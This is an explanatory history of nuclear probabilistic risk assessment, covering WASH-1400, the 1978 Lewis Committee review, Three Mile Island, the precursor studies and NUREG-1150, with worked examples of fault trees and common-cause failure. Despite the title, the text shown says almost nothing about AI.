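# Nuclear probabilistic risk assessment from WASH-1400 to Fukushima: its history, its limits and the lessons drawn for AI

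## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) and how it calculated the risk of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated system will fail badly and how much harm would follow. Analysts list the paths that lead to failure, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities along each path. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short official history, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. PRA matured in nuclear power, where the worst accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, and it now plays a large part in how the United States regulates its reactors. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have recently looked to it as a model.

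The first full PRA of nuclear power plants was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its document number. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. No plant of the type it studied had ever had a meltdown, so the number had to come from calculation.

### Decay heat and redundancy

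A nuclear plant makes electricity by splitting uranium atoms, a process called fission. Fission heats rods of uranium fuel, water flowing past the rods carries the heat away, and steam made with that heat drives a turbine. Operators can stop fission quickly by pushing control rods into the core, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay.

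Right after shutdown, this decay heat is about 7% of the reactor's earlier power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For a large plant of the 1970s, which produced some 3,200 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts. The decay heat drops fast at first and then slowly, so water has to keep moving over the fuel long after the reactor is off. Without water, the fuel heats up to around 5,000°F (about 2,800°C) and melts. The molten mass can then melt through the concrete floor of the containment, the nearly leaktight building around the reactor. About 98% of the radioactivity stays inside the fuel as long as the fuel stays cool, so a core melt is the accident that matters for people living nearby.

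Plants therefore have several ways of getting water to the core. If a pipe in the normal cooling circuit breaks, an emergency core cooling system pumps in more. If the plant loses electricity from the outside grid, on-site diesel generators run the pumps. Designers also add redundancy, which means installing duplicates, such as two generators where one would be enough, so that a single broken part can't disable the whole function. Redundancy helps less if the duplicates can fail together, and much of the argument about PRA is about whether they can.

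### A worst case without a probability

Before PRA, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both regulated and promoted nuclear power in the United States, worked from a list of "credible" accidents. A designer had to show that the plant could cope with each one. Engineering judgement determined which accidents were too unlikely to list.

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory of how bad a reactor accident could get. Congress was deciding how far the government should cover the industry's liability and wanted an upper limit on the damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports the estimate that a sudden loss of cooling water, if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed, might kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident, and they put it at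 roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The agency admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

So opponents of nuclear power had a frightening estimate of the consequences, and the AEC had no solid estimate of the probability. An update in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown and now held more radioactive material. The AEC tried again to estimate the probability and got two answers. A contractor working from very limited operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgement, put the probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. The two answers differ by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC did not publish the update.

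By the early 1970s, according to Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was under pressure from several directions. A senator asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740, a federal court ordered the AEC to take environmental hazards more seriously, and the new Environmental Protection Agency asked why the AEC thought the worst accidents were not worth analysing. Some of the AEC's leaders wanted a study that would supersede WASH-740. Others, on the technical side, thought probabilities might help them regulate. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser who wanted the study, still asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

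He had reason to worry. Bartel recounts that General Electric tried in 1953 to calculate the probability of disaster at the government's Hanford reactors and conceded within eight months that it couldn't get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways the reactors could fail, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

### Event trees and fault trees

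By 1972 there were better tools, which estimated the chance of an event nobody had seen by breaking it into events that people had seen often. For example, nobody has watched a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but anyone can calculate the chance (about one in 10^15) by multiplying one half by itself fifty times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this example to introduce its method. WASH-1400 combined two kinds of diagram.

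An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident, such as a broken pipe. The analyst takes the safety systems in the order they come into play and splits the path at each one, according to whether the system works or fails. The study's simplified example starts with a large pipe break and branches on electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment itself. With two outcomes at each of these four steps, there are 16 paths. The analyst strikes out about half of them, which make no sense because nothing else can run once the power has gone. Each remaining path is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the way.

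Those failure probabilities come from fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs and Boeing used for missiles in the 1960s. The engineer starts from a failed system and lists what could have caused the failure, then does the same for each cause, down to pumps, valves and human errors for which data exist. AND gates and OR gates join the levels. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough, so their probabilities roughly add. Suppose the safety systems need both alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current for the controls, and each supply fails one time in 1,000. Losing either supply disables the systems, so they lose the power they need about two times in 1,000. The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the case where both supplies fail, but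 with probabilities this small the difference hardly matters.

An invented example puts the pieces together. A plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year. It has two diesel generators, either of which could run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a limited time to get power back before the fuel overheats, and 1 time in 10 they don't manage it. The generators sit under an AND gate, so the chance that both fail is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. Then:

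0.1 per year × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000004 per year

That is 4 core melts in a million reactor-years. WASH-1400 did much the same calculation for one of its actual plants. Outside power failed 0.2 times a year, the backup supply of cooling water then failed 1.5 times in 10,000, and power stayed off for more than about an hour 1 time in 5. Multiplying these gives 6 core melts in a million reactor-years.

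### When both generators fail for the same reason

The invented example assumes that the second generator's chance of failing is still 1 in 50 after the first one has failed. Often it won't be. Both may draw on the same contaminated fuel, or stand in the same basement when it floods, or have had a visit that morning from the same careless technician. This is a common-cause failure: several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause. (The authors of WASH-1400 wrote "common mode failure".)

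The beta-factor model is a simple way to put this into the arithmetic. Call the probability that a given generator fails Q, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause strikes both machines. Then both can fail in two ways, from a shared cause or from two separate ones that happen to coincide:

Q(both) = βQ + ((1−β)Q)²

With Q at 0.02 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.000324. The chance of losing both generators is therefore about 1 in 430, compared with 1 in 2,500 if they failed independently. The frequency of core melt rises nearly sixfold, from 4 to about 23 in a million per year, although each generator is as reliable as before.

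The shared term makes up about 86% of the new total, which changes how a plant's owner should reduce the risk. Adding a third generator of the same kind would cut the risk fifty-fold if failures were independent, but only from about 23 in a million to about 20 if the shared causes strike all three machines. Spending the money on keeping floodwater out would reduce the risk far more. β is hard to measure because double failures are rare, and the result is nearly proportional to it. Doubling β to 0.2 gives about 43 in a million.

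WASH-1400 called failures with a shared cause the most uncertain area of its work and looked for them at every stage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that the search had found some. At one plant, two reactors shared a spare diesel generator, which could serve only one of them if the outside power failed. At the same plant, two valves in a row separated the reactor's high-pressure water from pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. One valve could stick open without anybody noticing, leaving only the second to prevent an accident. WASH-1400 calculated that the failure of both valves dominated the plant's largest releases of radioactivity, and that testing the valves separately each month would make it about 20 times less likely. The test was a good idea even if the absolute numbers were wrong.

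It is easier to find a link between failures than to estimate its strength. For the chance that an earthquake would disable two safety systems at once, WASH-1400 used the geometric mean of the probabilities under complete independence and complete dependence. Reviewers later attacked this kind of shortcut.

### The study and its numbers

The AEC wanted an outsider in charge and chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen worked part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project from day to day. The agency had first expected the study to need a few staff members and about $200,000. It took three years, 60 people plus consultants, 70 person-years of work and about $4 million. Congress broke up the AEC during the study, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final report in October 1975.

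Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail: Surry 1 in Virginia, which has a pressurised water reactor, and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, which has a boiling water reactor. A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, while a boiling water reactor lets it boil. The team then applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected the United States to have by about 1980. It argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk, since later plants had to meet stricter rules. That may be right on average, but the shared generator is specific to Surry, and other sites would have had their own peculiarities.

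Nuclear plants had not been running long enough to provide failure rates for pumps, valves and people, so the team borrowed records from chemical works and coal and oil power stations. For most of these rates, the top of the uncertainty range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer drew a random value from each range, calculated the chance that the whole system would fail, and repeated this many times. The spread of the answers gave the error band, the range in which the analysts expected the true value to lie. This procedure carries uncertainty about the inputs through to the result, but it doesn't account for a path that is missing from the tree.

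The team estimated the frequency of core melt at 6 in 100,000 reactor-years for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom, and combined these into 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the chance that one of them melts is one in 200 each year. The notes to the study's main graphs say that the accident probabilities are uncertain by a factor of 5 either way. Applied to core melt, that gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the upper bound for core melt slightly higher, at 3 in 10,000, or about one in 3,300.

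As a check, WASH-1400 cited almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if core melts were ten times as frequent as the study calculated, the chance of having none in 2,000 reactor-years would be more than a third.

The calculated risk of one in 20,000 came as a shock. It was 50 times higher than the one in a million that, Wellock notes, regulators had long had in mind. Rasmussen himself had given the AEC a figure close to one in a million in 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work. The sources of the risk were also unexpected. Regulators had based their rules on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which contributed about 3 in a million at Surry. Breaks of between half an inch and two inches contributed about 20 in a million, because they happen more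 often and the systems for coping with them were not much more dependable. Human error and faulty maintenance mattered in roughly half the safety systems.

The second half of the calculation made the risk to the public look small. The team combined different sizes of release with different weather and different numbers of people downwind, 140,000 combinations in all. It concluded that most core melts would kill nobody in the short run, because the molten fuel would sink into the ground and leave much of its radioactivity there. The worst case on the list, with 3,300 early deaths, required a very large release, bad weather and wind blowing towards a crowded area all at once. The team gave it a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year, again by multiplying probabilities, on the assumption that accident, weather and population were independent.

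### What the executive summary told the public

Few people read the technical appendices. The best-known number in the short executive summary was a one in 5 billion chance per year that a reactor accident would kill a given person living within 25 miles of a plant. The team calculated this average by dividing the 0.003 early deaths it expected each year from 100 reactors by the 15 million people who lived that close. The same table listed the chance of dying in a car accident as one in 4,000 and by lightning as one in 2 million.

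The summary also compared large disasters:

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 nuclear plants | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

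On these figures, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was exactly as likely as a meteorite strike that did. Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw their value for public relations. Critics later attacked them heavily for setting well-measured risks, such as air crashes, beside very uncertain ones. The comparisons also count only deaths soon after the accident. The team estimated later cancer deaths separately, and in the largest accident these could reach about 1,500 a year for some decades, spread over 10 million people. The summary reported them in a separate table, next to the 17,000 cancer deaths that such a population would have each year anyway.

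One question in the summary was how the team knew it had included every accident, which is the problem of completeness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that there was "no way of proving" it, but that a significant omission was unlikely. It argued that the team had located every large store of radioactivity in a plant, that nearly all of the radioactivity is in the fuel, and that a large release requires the fuel to melt. Fuel melts only if it makes heat faster than the cooling removes it, which can happen only if the water escapes or something upsets the balance between power and cooling. Every serious accident must therefore involve one of these conditions, which engineers had studied for over 20 years.

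This is a good argument as far as it goes, and it rules out whole classes of surprise. But it limits the ways an accident can end, while the frequency depends on the ways an accident can begin, and there may be any number of those. Fire is one example. The team had judged, without calculating, that fires added little to the risk. In March 1975, while the team was still at work, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then calculated that fires like that one might add about 20% to the frequency of core melt from all other causes. It decided that this fell within the existing error band and left the total unchanged.

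WASH-1400 also left sabotage out of the total, because nobody could find a convincing way to put a probability on it. It gave earthquakes, tornadoes and floods a few paragraphs each and judged their share of the risk to be small or negligible. It noted that designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves that "can be expected", and it rated the danger from tidal waves as negligible.

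## The Lewis Committee's review of 1978 and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979

WASH-1400 came under official review because of its executive summary. Morris Udall, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on interior affairs, wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included critics of WASH-1400, defenders of it, and people who had had no involvement with it.

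After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method of event trees and fault trees was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But they found that the error bands in WASH-1400 were "greatly understated", and they couldn't tell whether its estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low.

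These findings are compatible. The logic of a fault tree is sound, and errors come from the numbers that analysts put into the tree and the branches they leave out.

### Errors in both directions

The committee wouldn't say whether the figure was too high or too low because it had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had handled shared causes of failure badly and might have missed some possible accidents, which would make the figure too low. But the team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make the figure too high. Nobody could quantify any of these errors, so their net effect was unknown.

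Lewis and colleagues were more certain that the error bands were too narrow. The WASH-1400 team had claimed to be right within a factor of 5, and the committee had no better number to offer. But some of the input ranges rested on a handful of data points, and the team had extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without widening the band, even though the reactors differed in ways that affected the risk. The boiling water reactor it studied had an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps, which cut the chance of a melt tenfold in accidents where the control rods failed to insert. Many other reactors had no such trip in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

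The committee did defend the study's use of expert opinion where data ran out, a practice critics had strongly attacked. The starting odds in horse races are also opinions, and over many races they match the results remarkably well. But the people who set those odds have watched many races, whereas nobody had any experience of a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. The committee wanted extra caution wherever a result depended on a guess about such an event.

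Outsiders might have caught more of the mistakes if they had been able to follow the calculations. WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues compared looking something up in it to "the search for the verb in a German sentence". The team had also dismissed some good criticism. It answered a concern about contaminated groundwater by saying that strontium-90 seeping into a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted level. The committee repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted level. The team had defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate came within a factor of 4 of the observed one, but it didn't mention that these cases were simple devices such as meters and switches, where one known component determines the failure rate. One company's reviewer told the committee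 that he had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them were still in the final version.

### Three control rods

The committee's harshest words were for the way the team had estimated shared failures. Its main example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. The team worked out two extreme cases and took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

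If the rods fail independently: (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables all three: 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

Geometric mean: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This was the "square-root bounding model". Its result, 10⁻⁹, is a thousand times larger than one bound and a thousand times smaller than the other. If an analyst doesn't know which case is true and gives each an even chance, the probability of failure is the ordinary average of the two, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the model's result. The average would be 10⁻⁹ only if the analyst were 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently.

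Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They called the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the true value lay symmetrically between the lower and upper bounds. An ordinary average would also be wrong, because it depends on the same invented upper bound. With so little evidence, the committee preferred to report a range and carry it through the rest of the calculation.

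There was also real evidence from a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, where the whole system for inserting the rods failed. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If the crew tests the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate for the system, a much smaller gap than the factor of 500 for the three rods, but the figure rests on a single event.

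The team had used the same square root for earthquakes, and had also overlooked the number of different pairs of safety systems that an earthquake might disable. Assuming that safety systems fail independently is a poor starting point because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. Lewis and colleagues didn't accept that earthquakes, fires or accidents started by people added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 had concluded.

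Analysts have since replaced this kind of guess with counts of actual failures. US plants report equipment failures to a shared industry database, where one engineer codes each record and a second checks the coding. Analysts can use these records to estimate β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. Suppose the records for pairs of diesel generators hold 48 events in which one generator failed and 2 in which both did. That makes 52 generator failures, 4 of them shared, so β is 4/52, or about 0.08. Two double failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% range for β runs from about 0.01 to 0.23.

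### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry fire of March 1975 was the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor until then. The plant had rules for keeping the cables of duplicate safety systems apart, so that a fire in one cable tray couldn't disable all the systems. The builders had broken those rules in places, and the fire disabled several supposedly independent systems.

The reactor had shut down, but its decay heat was still boiling off water that the crew had to replace. To do so, they had to keep the pressure low with relief valves. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire. After five and a half hours the other four failed, and the pressure rose. The only pump that could still add water was one meant for driving the control rods, and it was too small to keep up for long, but the crew got the valves working again in time.

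WASH-1400 estimated how close the plant had come to a meltdown. The team calculated the chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the fuel was hotter and the water was boiling away faster. It assumed that the valves failed at random, at a constant rate, with an average life equal to the five and a half hours observed. On that assumption, the chance of an earlier failure is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

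But the valves had failed because the shared tank of compressed air they ran on was empty after hours of frequent use, not at random. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that has just done 250 miles on a full tank of petrol roughly a one in seven chance of doing 500 miles on the next tank. The wrong model probably made the fire look more dangerous than it was, since an air tank that lasted five and a half hours was unlikely to run out in one hour, but in another case the same mistake could hide a danger. The team put the chance of a meltdown, given the fire, at 1 in 300. The committee declined to say whether that was about right, because it could find few steps in the accident that were a matter of chance.

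Fires are hard to model with event trees because each branch allows only two outcomes, while a fire can vary in size and in how soon the crew puts it out.

The committee also saw a problem in how WASH-1400 dealt with shared causes. Its team first discarded the accident sequences that looked too improbable to matter, then looked for shared causes in the rest. But a sequence may look improbable only because it needs several separate failures, and a fire or a flood can cause all of them together. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the best protection was to deal with the shared causes directly, since most were known. Their list included fires, earthquakes, sabotage, human error, floods and tsunamis.

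### Can a list of accidents be complete?

WASH-1400 had conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete. Lewis and colleagues agreed that completeness in the mathematical sense is impossible, and asked the more practical question of whether the missing accidents could at least double the total risk.

Most of the committee's evidence was reassuring. In the three years since WASH-1400 was published, nobody had found a new accident sequence large enough to double or triple its risk estimate. If it had missed important accidents, their precursors should have begun to appear over several hundred reactor-years of operation. These would be incidents that one or more further failures would have turned into severe accidents. Nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor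 at most, and not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, dissented in two footnotes. He doubted that the method could establish with high confidence that the chance of a core melt in something as complex as a nuclear plant was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was about one in 130 per reactor-year, at 95% confidence, after 400 reactor-years without a melt. WASH-1400 put the rate 150 times lower. That difference rests entirely on calculation, which has to add up many small probabilities, including those of sequences nobody has thought of. The reply to von Hippel is that the WASH-1400 team had analysed the main safety systems in detail and taken its failure rates from real equipment. This supports a figure below one in 130, but how far below is harder to say. The lack of known precursors doesn't settle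 it, because a precursor counts only if somebody notices and understands it.

### The regulator's statement and the industry's reply

In 1975 the NRC had called WASH-1400 "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The NRC accepted that the peer review had been inadequate and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of PRA in its decisions.

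The NRC's instructions to its staff show how it meant to do both. The staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but couldn't make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could send out copies of the study only with the committee's review attached. Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience", a caveat that closely followed the wording of von Hippel's footnote.

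Comparisons between designs deserve more trust than estimates of total risk because the same error can affect both designs. If an analyst has overestimated the failure rate of every pump by a factor of three, two designs that use the same pumps may still come out in the right order. But the comparison can be wrong if one design is exposed to a shared cause of failure that the analyst has missed.

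The nuclear industry thought the committee had been too hard on WASH-1400's central figure. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body, had done its own review of the study and agreed with the committee on most points. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* put the study's mean result most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. It agreed with the committee that the error bars were too narrow, and put the factor at 13. The industry's consultants disagreed with the committee about whether anyone could say which way the central figure was wrong, and about accidents in which the control rods fail to go in.

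### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room indicated only whether the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had moved, so the operators believed it was shut.

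The emergency cooling came on automatically, as designed. But the operators had learned to watch the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure in the circuit, and that level was high. Fearing that the whole system would fill with water, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. The water dropped below the top of the core, which overheated. The President's Commission found that the core would have come through undamaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. Inspections years later showed that about half the core had melted. Very little of the most dangerous material escaped. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine got out, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling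 circuit.

A similar accident had begun in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. No harm resulted, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that at full power the core might well have lost its water. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies running the plants.

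The Lewis Committee was meeting during those months. Its argument about completeness relied on people recognising precursors when they occurred. Several engineers had recognised this one, but it still led to no action.

### Did WASH-1400 foresee the accident?

The President's Commission thought WASH-1400 had in a sense anticipated the accident, because the study ranked small leaks above the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. The commission added that, given the study's probabilities, an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in the more than 400 reactor-years US plants had run.

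This is right about the class of accident. WASH-1400 had also named human error and transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater) as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978, six months before the accident, that the NRC's research and rules still didn't reflect their importance.

The word "expected" doesn't fit the damage, though. At the study's own rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of even one melt in the 400 reactor-years accumulated by then was about 2%. An analyst could have expected a stuck valve and a small leak, but the core would not have melted if the operators had not also decided to turn down a safety system that was working.

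WASH-1400 did include human error, but mostly simpler kinds, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position or failing to act in time. It is much harder to foresee that a trained crew will misread the plant and do the wrong thing for what seems a good reason. Minogue (1983) made a similar distinction in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, on the NRC's later research, writing that PRA could readily predict the general sequence at Three Mile Island but didn't model the operators' mistaken action well. Lewis and colleagues had noted that operators might make an accident much better or much worse, and had guessed that WASH-1400 gave them too little credit. Operators had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry, but at Three Mile Island they turned a minor incident into a severe accident.

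Three Mile Island was some evidence that the study's central estimate was too low, but it gave little idea by how much. Dividing one accident by 400 reactor-years gives a rate 50 times the calculated one, but with only one event, the 95% range for the rate runs from about one in 16,000 to one in 70 per reactor-year. That range just excludes the central estimate of one in 20,000 but easily includes one in 4,000, the top of the study's own error band. At that rate, there would have been about a 10% chance of a melt by 1979. Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the rate look higher than it is.

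Defenders of the study could also enlarge the sample. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), a short paper in *Nuclear Technology*, discussed an EPRI report's conclusion that the error bands were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly understated". The paper added reactors around the world and in the US Navy to the sample and argued that the central estimate could be low by a factor of 4 at most. The naval record is weak evidence for this because naval reactors are different machines, and the Lewis Committee had doubted that their record applied to power plants.

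### Counting near-accidents

A better way to learn from so few accidents is to count near-accidents as well. The Lewis Committee had recommended analysing precursors with the methods of WASH-1400, and in 1979 the NRC began a programme to do this. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed about 19,400 reports of incidents at US plants from 1969 to 1979. They studied 529 closely, classed 169 as precursors, and drew an event tree for each precursor to estimate the chance that it would have led to severe core damage. For 52 of them, the estimate was at least about one in 1,000.

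Adding up these chances gives an equivalent number of accidents. An incident with a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage counts as a hundredth of an accident, and Three Mile Island counts as a whole one. Minarick and Kukielka divided this total by the number of reactor-years and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the core-melt figure in WASH-1400, although severe damage is a slightly broader category than a melt.

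Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the total, so the estimate carries much of the uncertainty of a single event. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where the two worked, wrote in the preface that the estimate might be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100. Dividing it by 100 would put it below the WASH-1400 estimate. He thought it quite likely that the two estimates did not differ significantly.

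The industry attacked the number at once. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the power companies had founded after Three Mile Island, concluded that it was 30 times too high. According to Minogue, the institute added the reactor-years up to 1982 but none of the precursors from after 1979, and assumed that the repairs made since the accident had worked. Adding years without their incidents is bound to lower the rate. Allowing for repairs makes sense when estimating the risk in 1982, but Minarick and Kukielka had estimated the risk in the 1970s. The institute had better grounds for objecting that their event trees were too general to reflect the equipment at particular plants and gave operators too little credit for improvising.

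After the reviews, the NRC's contractors lowered the estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue compared this with the PRAs that other teams had published by then, which averaged about 0.3 per 1,000, still six times the WASH-1400 figure. He considered the two results compatible if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California were left out. At Rancho Seco, a mishap with a light bulb had cut off power to many of the instruments. Leaving these events out again assumes that the repairs worked, and it removes the three worst events from a record meant to show how bad events could get. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the follow-up for 1980 and 1981, did report a lower frequency, and Minogue's preliminary figure for those years was about 0.25 per 1,000.

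The precursor study also suggested where WASH-1400 had gone wrong. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of the failure rates for individual safety functions and the frequencies of initiating events agreed with WASH-1400 within a factor of 10. This agreement was loose, and the NRC analyst Vesely planned to widen the error range on pumps and other active components from a factor of 3 either way to about 10. But this left most of the gap between the two studies unexplained. Minogue attributed the differences mainly to shared causes of failure and subtle interactions between systems, which the PRAs of the time could not model.

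## NUREG-1150 and the Fukushima Daiichi accident

WASH-1400 had analysed two reactors, at Surry and Peach Bottom, and applied the results to a hundred. In the 1980s the NRC began a new study that analysed each of five plants separately and gave a result for each. It covered Surry and Peach Bottom again, as well as Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. The final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, appeared in December 1990, and engineers usually call it NUREG-1150.

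Where data were lacking, the analysts used formal expert elicitation, in which several specialists answer a precisely defined question and each gives a range of values with probabilities instead of one best guess. The analysts carried these ranges through the whole calculation, from the frequency of core damage to the harm outside the plant, so disagreement between specialists widened the final range. This is better than taking the geometric mean of two invented bounds, but it can't correct for something all the specialists overlook.

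The NRC also had the work reviewed more thoroughly than in 1975. It published a first draft in February 1987 and, after extensive criticism, changed both the analysis and the report. Two committees then reviewed a second draft. One, under Herbert Kouts, included Rasmussen and safety experts from West Germany, Sweden and Britain. The American Nuclear Society set up the other. Taylor (1990) told the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* that both committees wanted the NRC to publish as soon as possible. By then the study had already led Zion's owner to promise changes that would make some of the accidents identified in the drafts less frequent, and the NRC recalculated Zion's figure.

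The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the plants, gives each core damage frequency as a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The top of each range is 10 to 100 times the bottom. At Grand Gulf, the median is about one in a million per reactor-year, but the top of the range is above one in 100,000. The ranges for Surry and Sequoyah overlap so much that the difference between their core damage frequencies means little.

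NUREG-1150's ranges weren't always wider than WASH-1400's error band, which ran a factor of 5 either way, or a factor of 25 in total. But the NRC was more open about what the new ranges left out. It advised caution with any frequency below one in 100,000, because accidents the analysts had not considered could make the true figure higher.

Analysts had found some of those accidents since 1975, including failures of the seals on the pumps that circulate cooling water in a pressurised water reactor. The seals need cooling, and if they fail, water leaks out of the reactor. Including these failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. Surry's estimated core damage frequency was still lower than in WASH-1400, partly because the owner had connected the emergency water systems of its two reactors so that each could supply the other.

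NUREG-1150 considered only reactors at power, but a French study of the same year found that accidents during shutdown could, in some conditions, be about as frequent as accidents at power. The NRC then commissioned shutdown studies of two plants (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*).

### Station blackout at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom's boiling water reactors have the same type of containment, the Mark I, as the reactors that later melted down at Fukushima. NUREG-1150 found that the largest source of core damage risk there, apart from earthquakes and fires, was station blackout, the loss of both outside electricity and the plant's own emergency alternating current.

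The NRC nevertheless rated the frequency of blackout there as low, because the plant had four diesel generators that its two reactors could share and better maintenance had cut the generators' failure rate to about a tenth. Shared generators and better maintenance protect against failures caused by wear or bad maintenance, but they do little against a flood that reaches all four generators.

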